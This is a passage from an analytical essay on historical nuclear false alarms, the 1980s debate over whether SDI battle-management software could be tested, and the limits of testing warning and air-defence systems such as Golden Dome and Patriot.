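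With the copy, engineers could feed the software a simulated attack without alarming anyone, but they still could not find out whether the simulation resembled a real attack. A more realistic scenario makes a better test but is harder to recognise as a test if it leaks.

Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Brown was more relaxed and told Carter that people at every level had shown good judgement. Brown lost his confidence in the computers the following June.

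### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them a message. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On 28 May, the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve center in Maryland briefly showed 9,000, as Brown told Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Nobody acted on these numbers, but NORAD began to investigate.

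The next failure, early on the morning of 3 June 1980, lasted half an hour. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, pieced together a timeline, in Washington time, from official reports that disagree on some points.

| Time | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | Officers there probably telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
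| 2:27 | | Strategic Air Command sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 to 2:29 | Strategic Air Command: display cleared | NORAD gave the all-clear; crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 land-based missiles, all of which had already landed | Pentagon duty officer called a display conference |
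| 2:40 | | NORAD judged the information false |
| 2:49 | | Pentagon duty officer widened the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reported that there was no attack |
| 2:57 | | Conference ended; Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute later |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers did not fit any pattern that an attack would produce and differed between command posts. It still took 33 minutes to end the alert. The senators write that the Pentagon officer called the larger conference to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous and sees no good reason for either conference. He suspects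 that the officers fell back on their checklists, which did not cover a display that nobody trusted.

NORAD also had trouble correcting the error because its own screen received the data by another route and stayed clear throughout. When the other command posts called, NORAD could tell them that the sensors had detected no attack, but not why their displays disagreed. Podvig asks what would happen if the display showed an assessment produced by AI. A call to NORAD might not help if NORAD did not know how the software had reached that assessment.

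A well-known story probably dates from the same night. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, and stray twos could have produced the figure 2,200. But Gates blamed an exercise tape, which points to November.

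After 3 June, NORAD installed software to catch the error and restored that night's computer configuration to try to reproduce the fault and find its source. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault returned, and the new software did not catch it in time. The false numbers again went out to the real command posts. Strategic Air Command received a count of 2,000 missiles and again sent its crews to start their engines, although people throughout the warning system had known for three days that a computer was producing false missile counts. NORAD reported within minutes that there was no attack, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. This was the second time in seven months that NORAD's work on its live system had set off a false alarm.

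Engineers traced the fault to a chip that cost 46 cents. The explanation is probably right but has gaps. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that the chip had not failed again in tests. Podvig points out that stray twos do not explain the 9,000 missiles of 28 May, or a display of 6 missiles at the Pentagon on 6 June.

NORAD removed missile counts from the line check. It also added an error-detecting code to its messages and a screen that showed its staff what they were sending to everyone else. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews, at least under most conditions.

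Engineers could have tested nearly all of this beforehand. They could have put a wrong digit into an outgoing message and watched what happened, or read the message format and noticed that a single wrong digit turned a line check into an attack report. The alarms of June 1980 are therefore weak evidence for Bläsius and Siekmann's claim that nobody can test a warning system properly. That claim is about judging whether an attack is real, whereas in June 1980 a communications link failed that NORAD had not tested well enough.

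After the repairs, Charles Bowsher, who headed the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that "false events have not stopped". He added that NORAD's computers and those of the other command posts could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known this since 1980, and about half of the differences remained.

Hart and Goldwater thought the June 1980 alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because starting an engine is reversible and a bomber needs many further orders before it attacks. Bowsher thought American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators seem right about those two days, but the officers dismissed the alarm mainly because the sensors showed no launches. On 15 March that year, the Soviet Union had fired four real missiles. If the chip had failed during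 those minutes, the satellites would have been detecting real launches. The political scientist Scott Sagan has similarly argued that the same faults could have turned out worse during Soviet missile tests or in a crisis.

### 26 September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The Soviet alarm of 1983 began when software misread a real signal. The Soviet Union had put Oko, a system of infrared satellites, into service in late 1982. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads about 15 minutes before they landed, and the satellites were supposed to extend the warning to about 30 minutes. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), Oko went into service before it was fully ready.

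*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably happened. Shortly after midnight Moscow time, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there it had an almost sideways view of the American missile fields, which lay at the visible edge of the Earth.

The designers had chosen this grazing angle to limit interference from sunlight reflected off the ground or low clouds. The infrared in this reflected light can hide a missile's plume or look like one. At a grazing angle, the light has to pass through a lot of air, which absorbs much of the infrared. A rocket climbs above most of the air, so its plume stays bright.

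That night the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in line, which can happen near the autumn equinox. There were probably high clouds over Malmstrom, and the light they reflected had much less air to cross, so the atmosphere no longer filtered it out. The satellite's viewing angle was supposed to suppress reflected sunlight, but it made the clouds, which normally scatter light in all directions, act like mirrors and send a concentrated beam towards the satellite.

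The system reported one launch and then four more as different clouds caught the light. Petrov later told interviewers that the computer rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". Software of this kind can give unfamiliar input a high rating because it measures how well a signal fits the causes its engineers provided for, and a small, very bright infrared spot over a missile field fits a launch well. The rating does not account for the chance that the engineers left out the true cause.

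The repeated reports may have made things worse. Suppose that a single launch report is wrong one time in 100. If errors are independent, the chance that five reports are all wrong is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in ten billion

The five missile reports in 1983 had a single cause, sunlight reflecting off clouds. Once the sun and clouds were in position, five false reports were almost as likely as one. A program that treated the reports as independent would have wrongly calculated that an attack was almost certain.

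The engineers could have discovered this effect without a nuclear attack, because sunlight and clouds caused it. The autumn equinox of 1983 was probably the first since Oko entered service, so another year of trial operation might well have revealed the effect.

### Petrov's reasoning

Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command that night, had to confirm or reject the warning. He had learned to expect a massive attack, and he decided that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew the system unusually well. According to Russia Matters, he was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving Oko's programs and took regular shifts at the control center to stay familiar with the system. By most accounts, he telephoned his superiors after about five minutes to say the alarm was false. The radars, which would have picked up incoming missiles some minutes later, showed nothing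 unusual, according to Physics Today.

Petrov came to believe that the investigators wanted to blame him for the faults of hastily introduced equipment. Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic the next year. It viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle, so the sun could not dazzle both satellites at once. The engineers also changed the software to filter out such reflections. The backup used the same kind of sensor, infrared, but it was enough to catch this particular error because the error depended on the viewing angle.

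### Would software have rejected the alarm?

Bläsius and Siekmann write that a machine would possibly have judged the attack to be real and started a response. They have also made this claim in English, without the "possibly". They are right about the machine that was there, since Oko's software reported sunlight as five launches. It is harder to say what a program in Petrov's place would have done with that report.

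A very simple program that required radar to confirm satellite reports would have rejected the 1983 alarm without any knowledge of politics. Bläsius and Siekmann's example therefore does not show that automation as such would have failed, since the outcome would have depended on which checks the engineers built in.

The weakness of this reply is that the rule takes time. The Soviet Union built Oko to get about 15 minutes more warning than its radars gave, and a program that waits for the radars loses those minutes. A government that wants to launch before the warheads land will be tempted to relax the rule, or to let the satellites alone trigger the early steps.

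Engineers could also have turned Petrov's argument into a rule, for example by dismissing any attack with fewer than 100 missiles. That rule would have worked in 1983, but it would have supported the false alarm of November 1979, when the screen showed 1,400 missiles. It would also dismiss a real attack by a few missiles aimed at the leadership. In 1979 and 1980, comparing the warnings with the direct sensor data exposed the false alarms, and a computer can make that comparison faster than an officer can.

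The three alarms are poor evidence that humans judge better than machines. Petrov knew enough to doubt the system itself, whereas a program can only carry out such a check if somebody thought of it in advance. But many officers would have lacked Petrov's knowledge, and Bläsius and Siekmann concede that the result of a human decision can depend on who is on duty.

The right check for exposing a false alarm varies a lot from case to case. On 5 October 1960, a new American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system reported a missile attack. A radar measures distance by timing its echo, and an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, far longer than one from a missile. The computer probably matched the moon's echo to a later pulse and so placed the object much too close. According to Bläsius and Siekmann, the crew rejected the alarm because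 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket whose launch notice had not reached the radar crew. The radar's measurements were correct, and the error was in identifying the object. A single missile from a submarine could have been meant to blind the radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia's satellites watched the American missile fields and not the sea off Norway, so they could not have identified the rocket, only shown that no larger attack was following it.

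### How close 1983 came to war

Bläsius and Siekmann write that Petrov prevented a catastrophic nuclear strike and counterstrike. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* says only that he may have done so. Podvig thinks Petrov acted rightly and bravely but doubts that he prevented a war.

Podvig's main reason is that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning in 1983. It had built its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. After a warning, the leaders could issue a preliminary command that made the forces ready to fire, but Podvig is sure that the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions on its soil before firing. At least three command centers above Petrov would also have assessed the alarm, which probably reached them automatically, whatever he did.

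This is a strong objection to the popular story. In 2000, Podvig and his two co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous" and said it was unclear who could have ordered a launch, so his later view seems to rest on more study of Soviet procedure. Even if he is right, there was still some danger. A preliminary command during the tense autumn of 1983 would have removed one barrier to a launch, and a second error or an accidental explosion could have mattered more. But the popular story usually leaves out the several things that would still have had to go wrong after Petrov.

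Podvig's objection supports Bläsius and Siekmann's wider case. If he is right, the main protection in 1983 was a policy of waiting for the attack to land, which would have worked even with a less thoughtful officer on duty.

### Does an accidental nuclear war have to happen eventually?

All of these alarms ended harmlessly, but Bläsius thinks such luck must run out as long as the yearly risk stays above zero. With a constant risk of 1 percent a year and independent years, the chance of at least one accidental nuclear war in 50 years is:

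1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 percent

It rises to about 63 percent after 100 years and 99 percent after 500, and it tends to certainty.

If the yearly risk of war changes over time, war becomes certain in the long run only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. This assumes that the years are independent and that no single year's risk reaches 100 percent. If the risk halves every year, the sum stays finite, so war does not become certain.

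In an intermediate case, the risk is 1 percent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so war is certain eventually. But the chance of war over the first 50 years is only about 4 percent, and it takes around 10^30 years to reach 50 percent, vastly longer than the age of the universe. Even where Bläsius's claim is mathematically true, it may be no use for estimating the risk over the next century.

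The absence of an accidental nuclear war since 1960 is consistent with a wide range of yearly risks. If the risk were a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 66 years without such a war would be about 52 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 94 percent. The chance would be below one in 20, low enough to make the record surprising, only if the yearly risk were above roughly 4.5 percent.

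The false alarms do not show the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war either. A false alarm leads to war only if the checks fail and a leader then decides to fire, and nobody can estimate those two chances well from cases in which neither happened. Repairs like those of 1980 and 1984 lower the risk by removing particular causes. Bläsius and Siekmann expect other changes to raise it, because more states now have nuclear weapons and warning systems, and because they think climate change will cause more political crises. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither provides a figure for the risk.

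## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the argument that such software cannot be tested

NORAD could have found the weakness behind the June 1980 alarms with a simple test. In 1985, American computer scientists began to argue about the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, because nobody could test that software in a real attack. Reagan had announced the plan in March 1983, saying he wanted to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

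SDI needed a computer network, never built, to track thousands of warheads and decoys and assign weapons to them, a job the Pentagon called battle management. The software would first have had to warn of an attack and work out its source, its likely targets and the missiles' paths. These are the tasks of alert assessment, so much of the argument about SDI also applies to warning systems.

### Parnas's case

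David Parnas, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria in Canada, had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In 1985 the Pentagon's SDI office appointed him to a nine-member panel on battle-management computing, at $1,000 a day. According to The New York Times (1985), he reached his conclusions after attending the panel's first meeting and thinking the problem through. He resigned on 28 June. He did not object to weapons work in general and remained a consultant to the Navy.

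Parnas gave his reasons in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He argued that software is harder to test than older machines. If a small change in an amplifier's input always causes a small change in its output, engineers can test it at a few settings and trust the ones in between. A simple switching device jumps between states, but it has so few that engineers can test them all. A large program also jumps between states, so it may pass one test and fail on an almost identical case, and it has far too many states to test them all.

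Learned classifiers also have this problem. Most are now neural networks, which are usually continuous functions, like the amplifier. But the function can be so steep in places that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice changes the label.

SDI's programmers would not have known how the enemy would behave. They would have had to assume certain characteristics of Soviet missiles and decoys to choose the recognition method, the interval between measurements and the noise filters. The Soviet Union could have changed some of those characteristics on the day of battle. Parnas thought "subtle but fatal errors" were likely.

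Nobody could hold a realistic trial of SDI's software either, because the equivalent of an aircraft's flight test would have been a nuclear war. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software goes through long tests on the ground and then in flight, where pilots can come close to battle conditions, and bugs still turn up in combat.

There would have been no time to repair the software once a war had begun, because a missile attack would be over in about half an hour. Parnas described programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He thought software became reliable only through this kind of work.

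Finally, engineers had no experience with similar systems. In 1977 two Navy research centres had asked Parnas to write a second version of an existing Navy program, using the best methods that academics recommended. They expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. The methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and they worked best when the engineers had built something similar before. Parnas, who wrote "I am not a modest man," said he could not build the SDI software even with all the resources he wanted.

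Parnas did not expect AI to help. Expert systems, one branch of AI at the time, applied rules of thumb that engineers had collected from specialists. He found such rules inconsistent and incomplete. He also doubted that any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, in which case there were no specialists to ask. This objection is weaker now because learned classifiers don't need such rules. But they need labelled examples, and a defender has none of the decoys an enemy is keeping for a real attack.

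Parnas's argument applies less well to warning systems than to SDI. American warning radars and computers have run every day since about 1960, and engineers have repaired them after false alarms, a gradual correction that SDI would have lacked. But none of this experience comes from a nuclear attack, and very little comes from a serious crisis.

### Borning on the systems that already existed

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, applied the argument to working systems in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). He accepted that routine operation quickly exposes some faults, such as the radar that mistook the rising moon for missiles in 1960. But the systems also had to work during high tension, with American and Soviet forces both on alert, and the highest American warning conference, which included the president, had never met. A full test would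 require deliberately creating many such crises, which would be extremely dangerous.

The people and their equipment are also hard to test. Borning retells a story in which the NORAD general Paul Wagoner showed a visitor the special telephone to the Pentagon that he would use in such a conference. When he picked it up, nothing happened, and he explained that he had not known he had to dial 0 for the operator.

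Borning considers the hardest problem to be specifying what a system should do in every situation it may meet. A programmer can follow the specification perfectly and still produce a system that fails because the specification omitted something. Borning also cites an estimate that a fix has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new error. One such fix delayed the first space shuttle launch because it created a 1 in 67 chance that the onboard computers would start up out of step with one another.

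### The reply: test the parts

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, published *Summer Study 1985* in December 1985. It concluded that the computers and software for SDI were within reach of technology that could be developed in the next several years.

The panel agreed with Parnas more than this conclusion suggests. It accepted that nobody could run a full-scale test short of a war. It also judged the contractors' designs it had seen infeasible, partly because nobody could test them adequately, so its optimism was about a design that did not exist yet. The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an extra that would cost less than five percent of the total.

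In that design, small groups of satellites would choose their own targets, with little central coordination. The panel's early simulations suggested that weapons choosing independently would need only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. In return, engineers could test each group separately and infer how the whole would perform. The Eastport Study Group compared this to the American nuclear missile force, which has never had a full-scale test either. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can use that rate to estimate how the whole force would perform, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's.

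Parnas and Borning replied that a group that can fight alone has to do everything the whole system does, so its software is about as complex and as hard to test. They added that the groups would still affect one another. The groups would need to share data to track warheads accurately and distinguish them from decoys, and debris from one group's hit could confuse another group's sensors. Borning argued that only tests under realistic battle conditions could show whether anyone understood these interactions well.

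These answers are strong, though the first is slightly overstated. Loose coordination does remove some ways to fail, and testing one group can find many ordinary bugs. The comparison with missiles has a bigger weakness. If every group relies on the same wrong assumption about Soviet decoys, all of them will fail together, and separate tests based on that assumption will not reveal the error.

The panel hoped that different companies would write different software, so that an error in one system would probably not occur in the others. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar idea by having 27 programmers independently write versions of a small program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain,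 apparently because the programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. In SDI, the companies would also have used the same intelligence about Soviet decoys.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, rejected Parnas's argument. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. He also cited AT&T's telephone switching software, which worked without an end-to-end test. In a letter, McCarthy (1985) added that SDI's opponents had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure".

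McCarthy was right that no theorem shows that large programs must fail. But Parnas mainly argued that nobody could know whether the software would work, not that it would fail, although his remark that he could not build it blurs this distinction. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he drew the political conclusion that the United States could not give up nuclear deterrence for a defence it did not trust.

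The telephone network is a poor example for McCarthy's side because its engineers could watch it carry real calls every day, and a lost call did little harm. Designers at AT&T's Bell Labs told Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably when they first put it into the network. In January 1990, a bug in new switching software caused failures that spread across the country. Each switch that recovered from a fault sent messages that could knock out its neighbours, and about half of AT&T's long-distance calls failed for nine hours.

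Cohen and Seitz, two members of the Eastport panel, complained in *Star Wars Software* (1986) that Parnas was answering his own concerns and not the panel's report. Seitz and Parnas later sat on the advisory panel for *SDI* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. *SDI* called dependable software for advanced missile defence a "formidable challenge" because realistic testing was so difficult.

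### How many tests would be enough

Parnas argued without statistics, but a simple calculation shows how much testing a given level of confidence requires. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* at each event, and the events are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* events without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

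(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 events, testers need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

A short test can easily miss a fault like the shuttle's. The fault had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing at each start, so engineers would have needed about 200 clean starts to rule it out. With 50 starts, they would have had a 47 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

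In 1979, American duty officers held 1,622 display conferences. If a new system had to judge events at that pace, the required trials would take this long:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free events needed | Time at the 1979 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 2 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 18 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | about 1,800 years |

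In a 1993 paper on safety-critical software, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight-control software, for which a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*p* rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli also considered running several versions of a program side by side. The combined failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but proving that they do takes about as much testing as before.

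Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, found that if testers start with no strong opinion about a system and it then runs for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again. They concluded that other evidence, such as good development methods and earlier products from the same team, can add some confidence but cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability that testing can show and the reliability required.

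A warning system does not have to be as reliable as flight-control software. A limit of one false alarm in a thousand years, or about one in nine million hours, is roughly a hundred times less strict. But testers would still need 3,000 years without a false alarm to show that a system met it.

The best way to avoid needing so many trials is to use independent checks. Suppose satellites and radars each wrongly report an attack in fewer than one in 100 ambiguous events. Testers can show this with about 300 clean trials for each. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong together in fewer than one in 10,000 events, so 600 trials are enough to show a rate that would otherwise take 30,000. There is good reason to expect independent errors from two physically different sensors, whereas Butler and Finelli had no such reason to expect them from two versions of a program. But if one learned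 classifier combines the satellite and radar data, a single error in it can defeat both checks, and testers then need to run the 30,000 trials on the combined software.

### What peacetime can show

Engineers can measure peacetime false alarms with real data, so Bläsius and Siekmann's claim that simulation is the only way to test such systems is too broad. To do this, engineers run the new software alongside the old system on the same live signals and send its answers only to a log. As long as nobody attacks, every attack the new software reports is a false alarm, so no expert has to label the data.

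If the software runs for *t* years without a false alarm, the 3/*p* rule gives 95 percent confidence that it produces fewer than 3/*t* a year. One year without a false alarm is thus consistent with a rate of almost three a year, and ten years with a rate of about one every three years. Engineers can test faster by replaying old recordings. Twenty years of recordings replayed without a false alarm would lower the limit to about one in seven years, provided nobody had used them to build or adjust the software.

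Updates weaken this evidence because a classifier that engineers retrain every year is, strictly speaking, a new system each time, and its live record starts again. Engineers can run each new version on the old recordings, but if they keep correcting the software until it passes, the recordings gradually stop being a fair test.

Silent running also cannot show whether a program would recognize a real attack, since a program that never raised an alarm would pass. Real rocket launches partly fill this gap, but they test only detection and tracking.

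Signals change in a crisis. There may be more launches, more jamming and more aircraft in unusual places, and commanders may alter the thresholds. Some functions may run only in a crisis. Borning reports that James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, suggested to Congress that important parts of the system go under automatic control only then. This would reduce accidents in peacetime, but the automatic mode would have little real use behind it when a crisis came and an error would do the most harm.

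The 3/*p* rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the system will face, so it does not hold when an enemy chooses those conditions to deceive the system. If a classifier fails on one signal in a million and an enemy discovers which one, the failure rate in an attack could be close to 100 percent. Testers can and should hire people to play the enemy, but if those people cannot fool the system, that does not show that a real enemy would also fail.

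### What simulation adds

Simulation is the obvious substitute for the missing trials. The Eastport Study Group thought that very thorough simulation could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional testing. Engineers can simulate thousands of attacks, destroy half the sensors in each, and try combinations that would be too provocative to stage. McCarthy pointed out that a simulated battle can be more complex and demanding than a real one. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that simulation is a realistic test because a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one.

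These are good arguments for using simulation to find faults. A program that breaks down when 5,000 objects appear at once will do so whether the objects are real or simulated. But the Heritage Foundation's argument assumes that engineers know which signals a real attack would produce. If they are wrong, the tests will show only that the computer correctly processes signals that a real attack would not produce.

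Suppose that light decoys cool faster than heavy warheads in a simulation. Engineers train a classifier on the simulated objects, and it makes no errors on a million new ones from the same simulation. By the 3/*p* rule, its error rate on simulated objects is below three in a million. But if the enemy puts small heaters in the real decoys, the classifier may get nearly all of them wrong. Running a hundred million more simulations would not reveal this unless somebody thought to include the heaters.

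Borning made the same point about tests in general, that designers test for the circumstances they expect. Independent teams can write separate simulations and compare them, as the Eastport panel recommended. This catches many mistakes, but fewer of those that everybody in the field makes. Nobody had put the moon into the specification in 1960, so a simulation by the same people would probably have left it out.

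Calculations have the same limit. Borning discussed the physicist Richard Garwin's proposal to launch about 50 American missiles on satellite data alone, unarmed until a later command. Garwin calculated that the risk of random noise imitating the launch code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading" because it left out everything else that could go wrong. For instance, Soviet crews would see 50 missiles coming without knowing they were unarmed.

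The Eastport panel also wanted to check the deployed system regularly by feeding it simulated data. This tests the real equipment, which a laboratory simulation cannot do, but simulated data that reached NORAD's live displays caused the false alarm of November 1979.

### Test guidance and proofs

Guidance from the Pentagon's AI office now divides the testing of machine learning into four parts: testing the model alone, testing it inside the larger system, testing how people work with it, and testing the whole system under operational conditions. This is sensible, and the first three parts are possible for alert assessment. They would probably catch a classifier that fails when one sensor drops out, or a display that makes officers too trusting. The fourth part has the problem Parnas described, because nobody can create the operational conditions of a nuclear attack.

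The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* takes the stricter position that nobody can assure the safety of AI and that it should be kept out of the most critical nuclear systems. It also recommends replacing software with simpler hardware where possible. This approach suits the equipment that transmits launch orders, which has to do a few things exactly. It is harder to apply to sensor data, because any system has to sort the data somehow and crude rules make mistakes too.

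Methods for proving software correct have changed more than testing since 1985. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including untested ones. Parnas had seen these proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. The project took roughly 20 person-years. By 2026, AI had made such proofs much less work. A model can write the proof, and a small, well-understood program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model.

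Proofs could have prevented some of the failures at NORAD. Engineers could now prove that a single wrong digit can never turn a line check into an attack report, that test data cannot reach the live displays, and that the software will never report an attack as confirmed on satellite data alone. Parnas doubted in 1985 that anyone could prove even a small part of the SDI software correct, but that judgement is out of date for properties like these.

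He also objected that SDI had no specification worth proving anything against, because nobody knew exactly what the software should do, and this objection still holds. Borning suggested calling a proof of correctness a "proof of relative consistency", since it shows only that two formal descriptions agree. For example, the 1960 radar software could have matched its specification perfectly and still reported the moon as an attack.

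This limit is especially severe for learned classifiers. Engineers use them because nobody can write an exact specification of what distinguishes a missile from everything else in the sensor data. With such a specification, an ordinary program might do the job. Engineers can sometimes prove narrower properties, for example that the label will not change if every pixel in an image changes by less than a set amount. Such a proof covers small disturbances, but not a burning piece of debris that looks nothing like the training images.

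### Golden Dome

The United States has returned to the problem that Parnas thought unsolvable. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, which became known as Golden Dome. Like SDI, it is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. In May 2025, Trump promised a success rate close to 100 percent.

By the 3/*p* rule, testers would need about 300 realistic interceptions without a miss to be 95 percent confident that a defence stops at least 99 percent of missiles. The existing American defence against intercontinental missiles uses interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. Between 1999 and the end of 2023, it hit its target in 12 of 21 interception tests, or 57 percent. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34 to 78 percent. That range assumes that every test used the same system,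 but the Missile Defense Agency changed the interceptors during that period. The agency also chose the targets and decoys, which an enemy would choose in a real attack. In June 2025, the agency tested a new radar in Alaska, which tracked a missile target, but the test did not include an interception.

Planners can raise the odds by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 57 percent chance of hitting and the misses are independent, at least one of four would hit about 97 percent of the time. But if the software mistakes a decoy for the warhead, all four will probably head for the decoy. Tests of single interceptions cannot show how often that would happen in an attack with many warheads and unfamiliar decoys.

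The Eastport panel advised keeping the parts of such a defence loosely connected, so that tests of the parts would help testers judge the whole. Golden Dome's planners want a command network that shares data among sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space. This should improve tracking, but it also makes the whole harder to judge from its parts. Independent testers could examine how far each interceptor depends on the shared data and what happens when the data are wrong. In May 2025, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing by about half.

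## Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024, when tested systems misjudged aircraft

Parnas thought that military software became reliable only after people had used it in the field and repaired it. Of the systems that have gone through this process, air defence systems are the closest to nuclear warning systems. In both, computers combine radar readings into tracks and classify them, and crews have minutes or less to decide. Air defence crews, unlike nuclear crews, usually find out afterwards what the object was.

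### How Patriot classified a track

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies the objects it tracks by flight path and other features, including whether they answer an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. The battery sends a radio signal, and a transponder in a friendly aircraft replies with a code. Enemy missiles do not reply, and neither do friendly aircraft with broken transponders.

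John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, describes Patriot's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, a human is "in the loop", and Patriot fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, a human is "on the loop", and Patriot fires unless an operator stops it.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that ran briefly in the 1970s. Hawley thinks this much automation was reasonable for Safeguard, which would have operated at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly, and its program handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

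In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to approve each step, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 urging caution, but the Army then cut training and used less experienced crews.

Patriot also missed an attack in the 1991 Gulf War. On 25 February a Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer measured time less accurately the longer it ran. After about 100 hours it was off by a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than 500 metres, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A test lasting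 a few days would have shown the effect of running it that long.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

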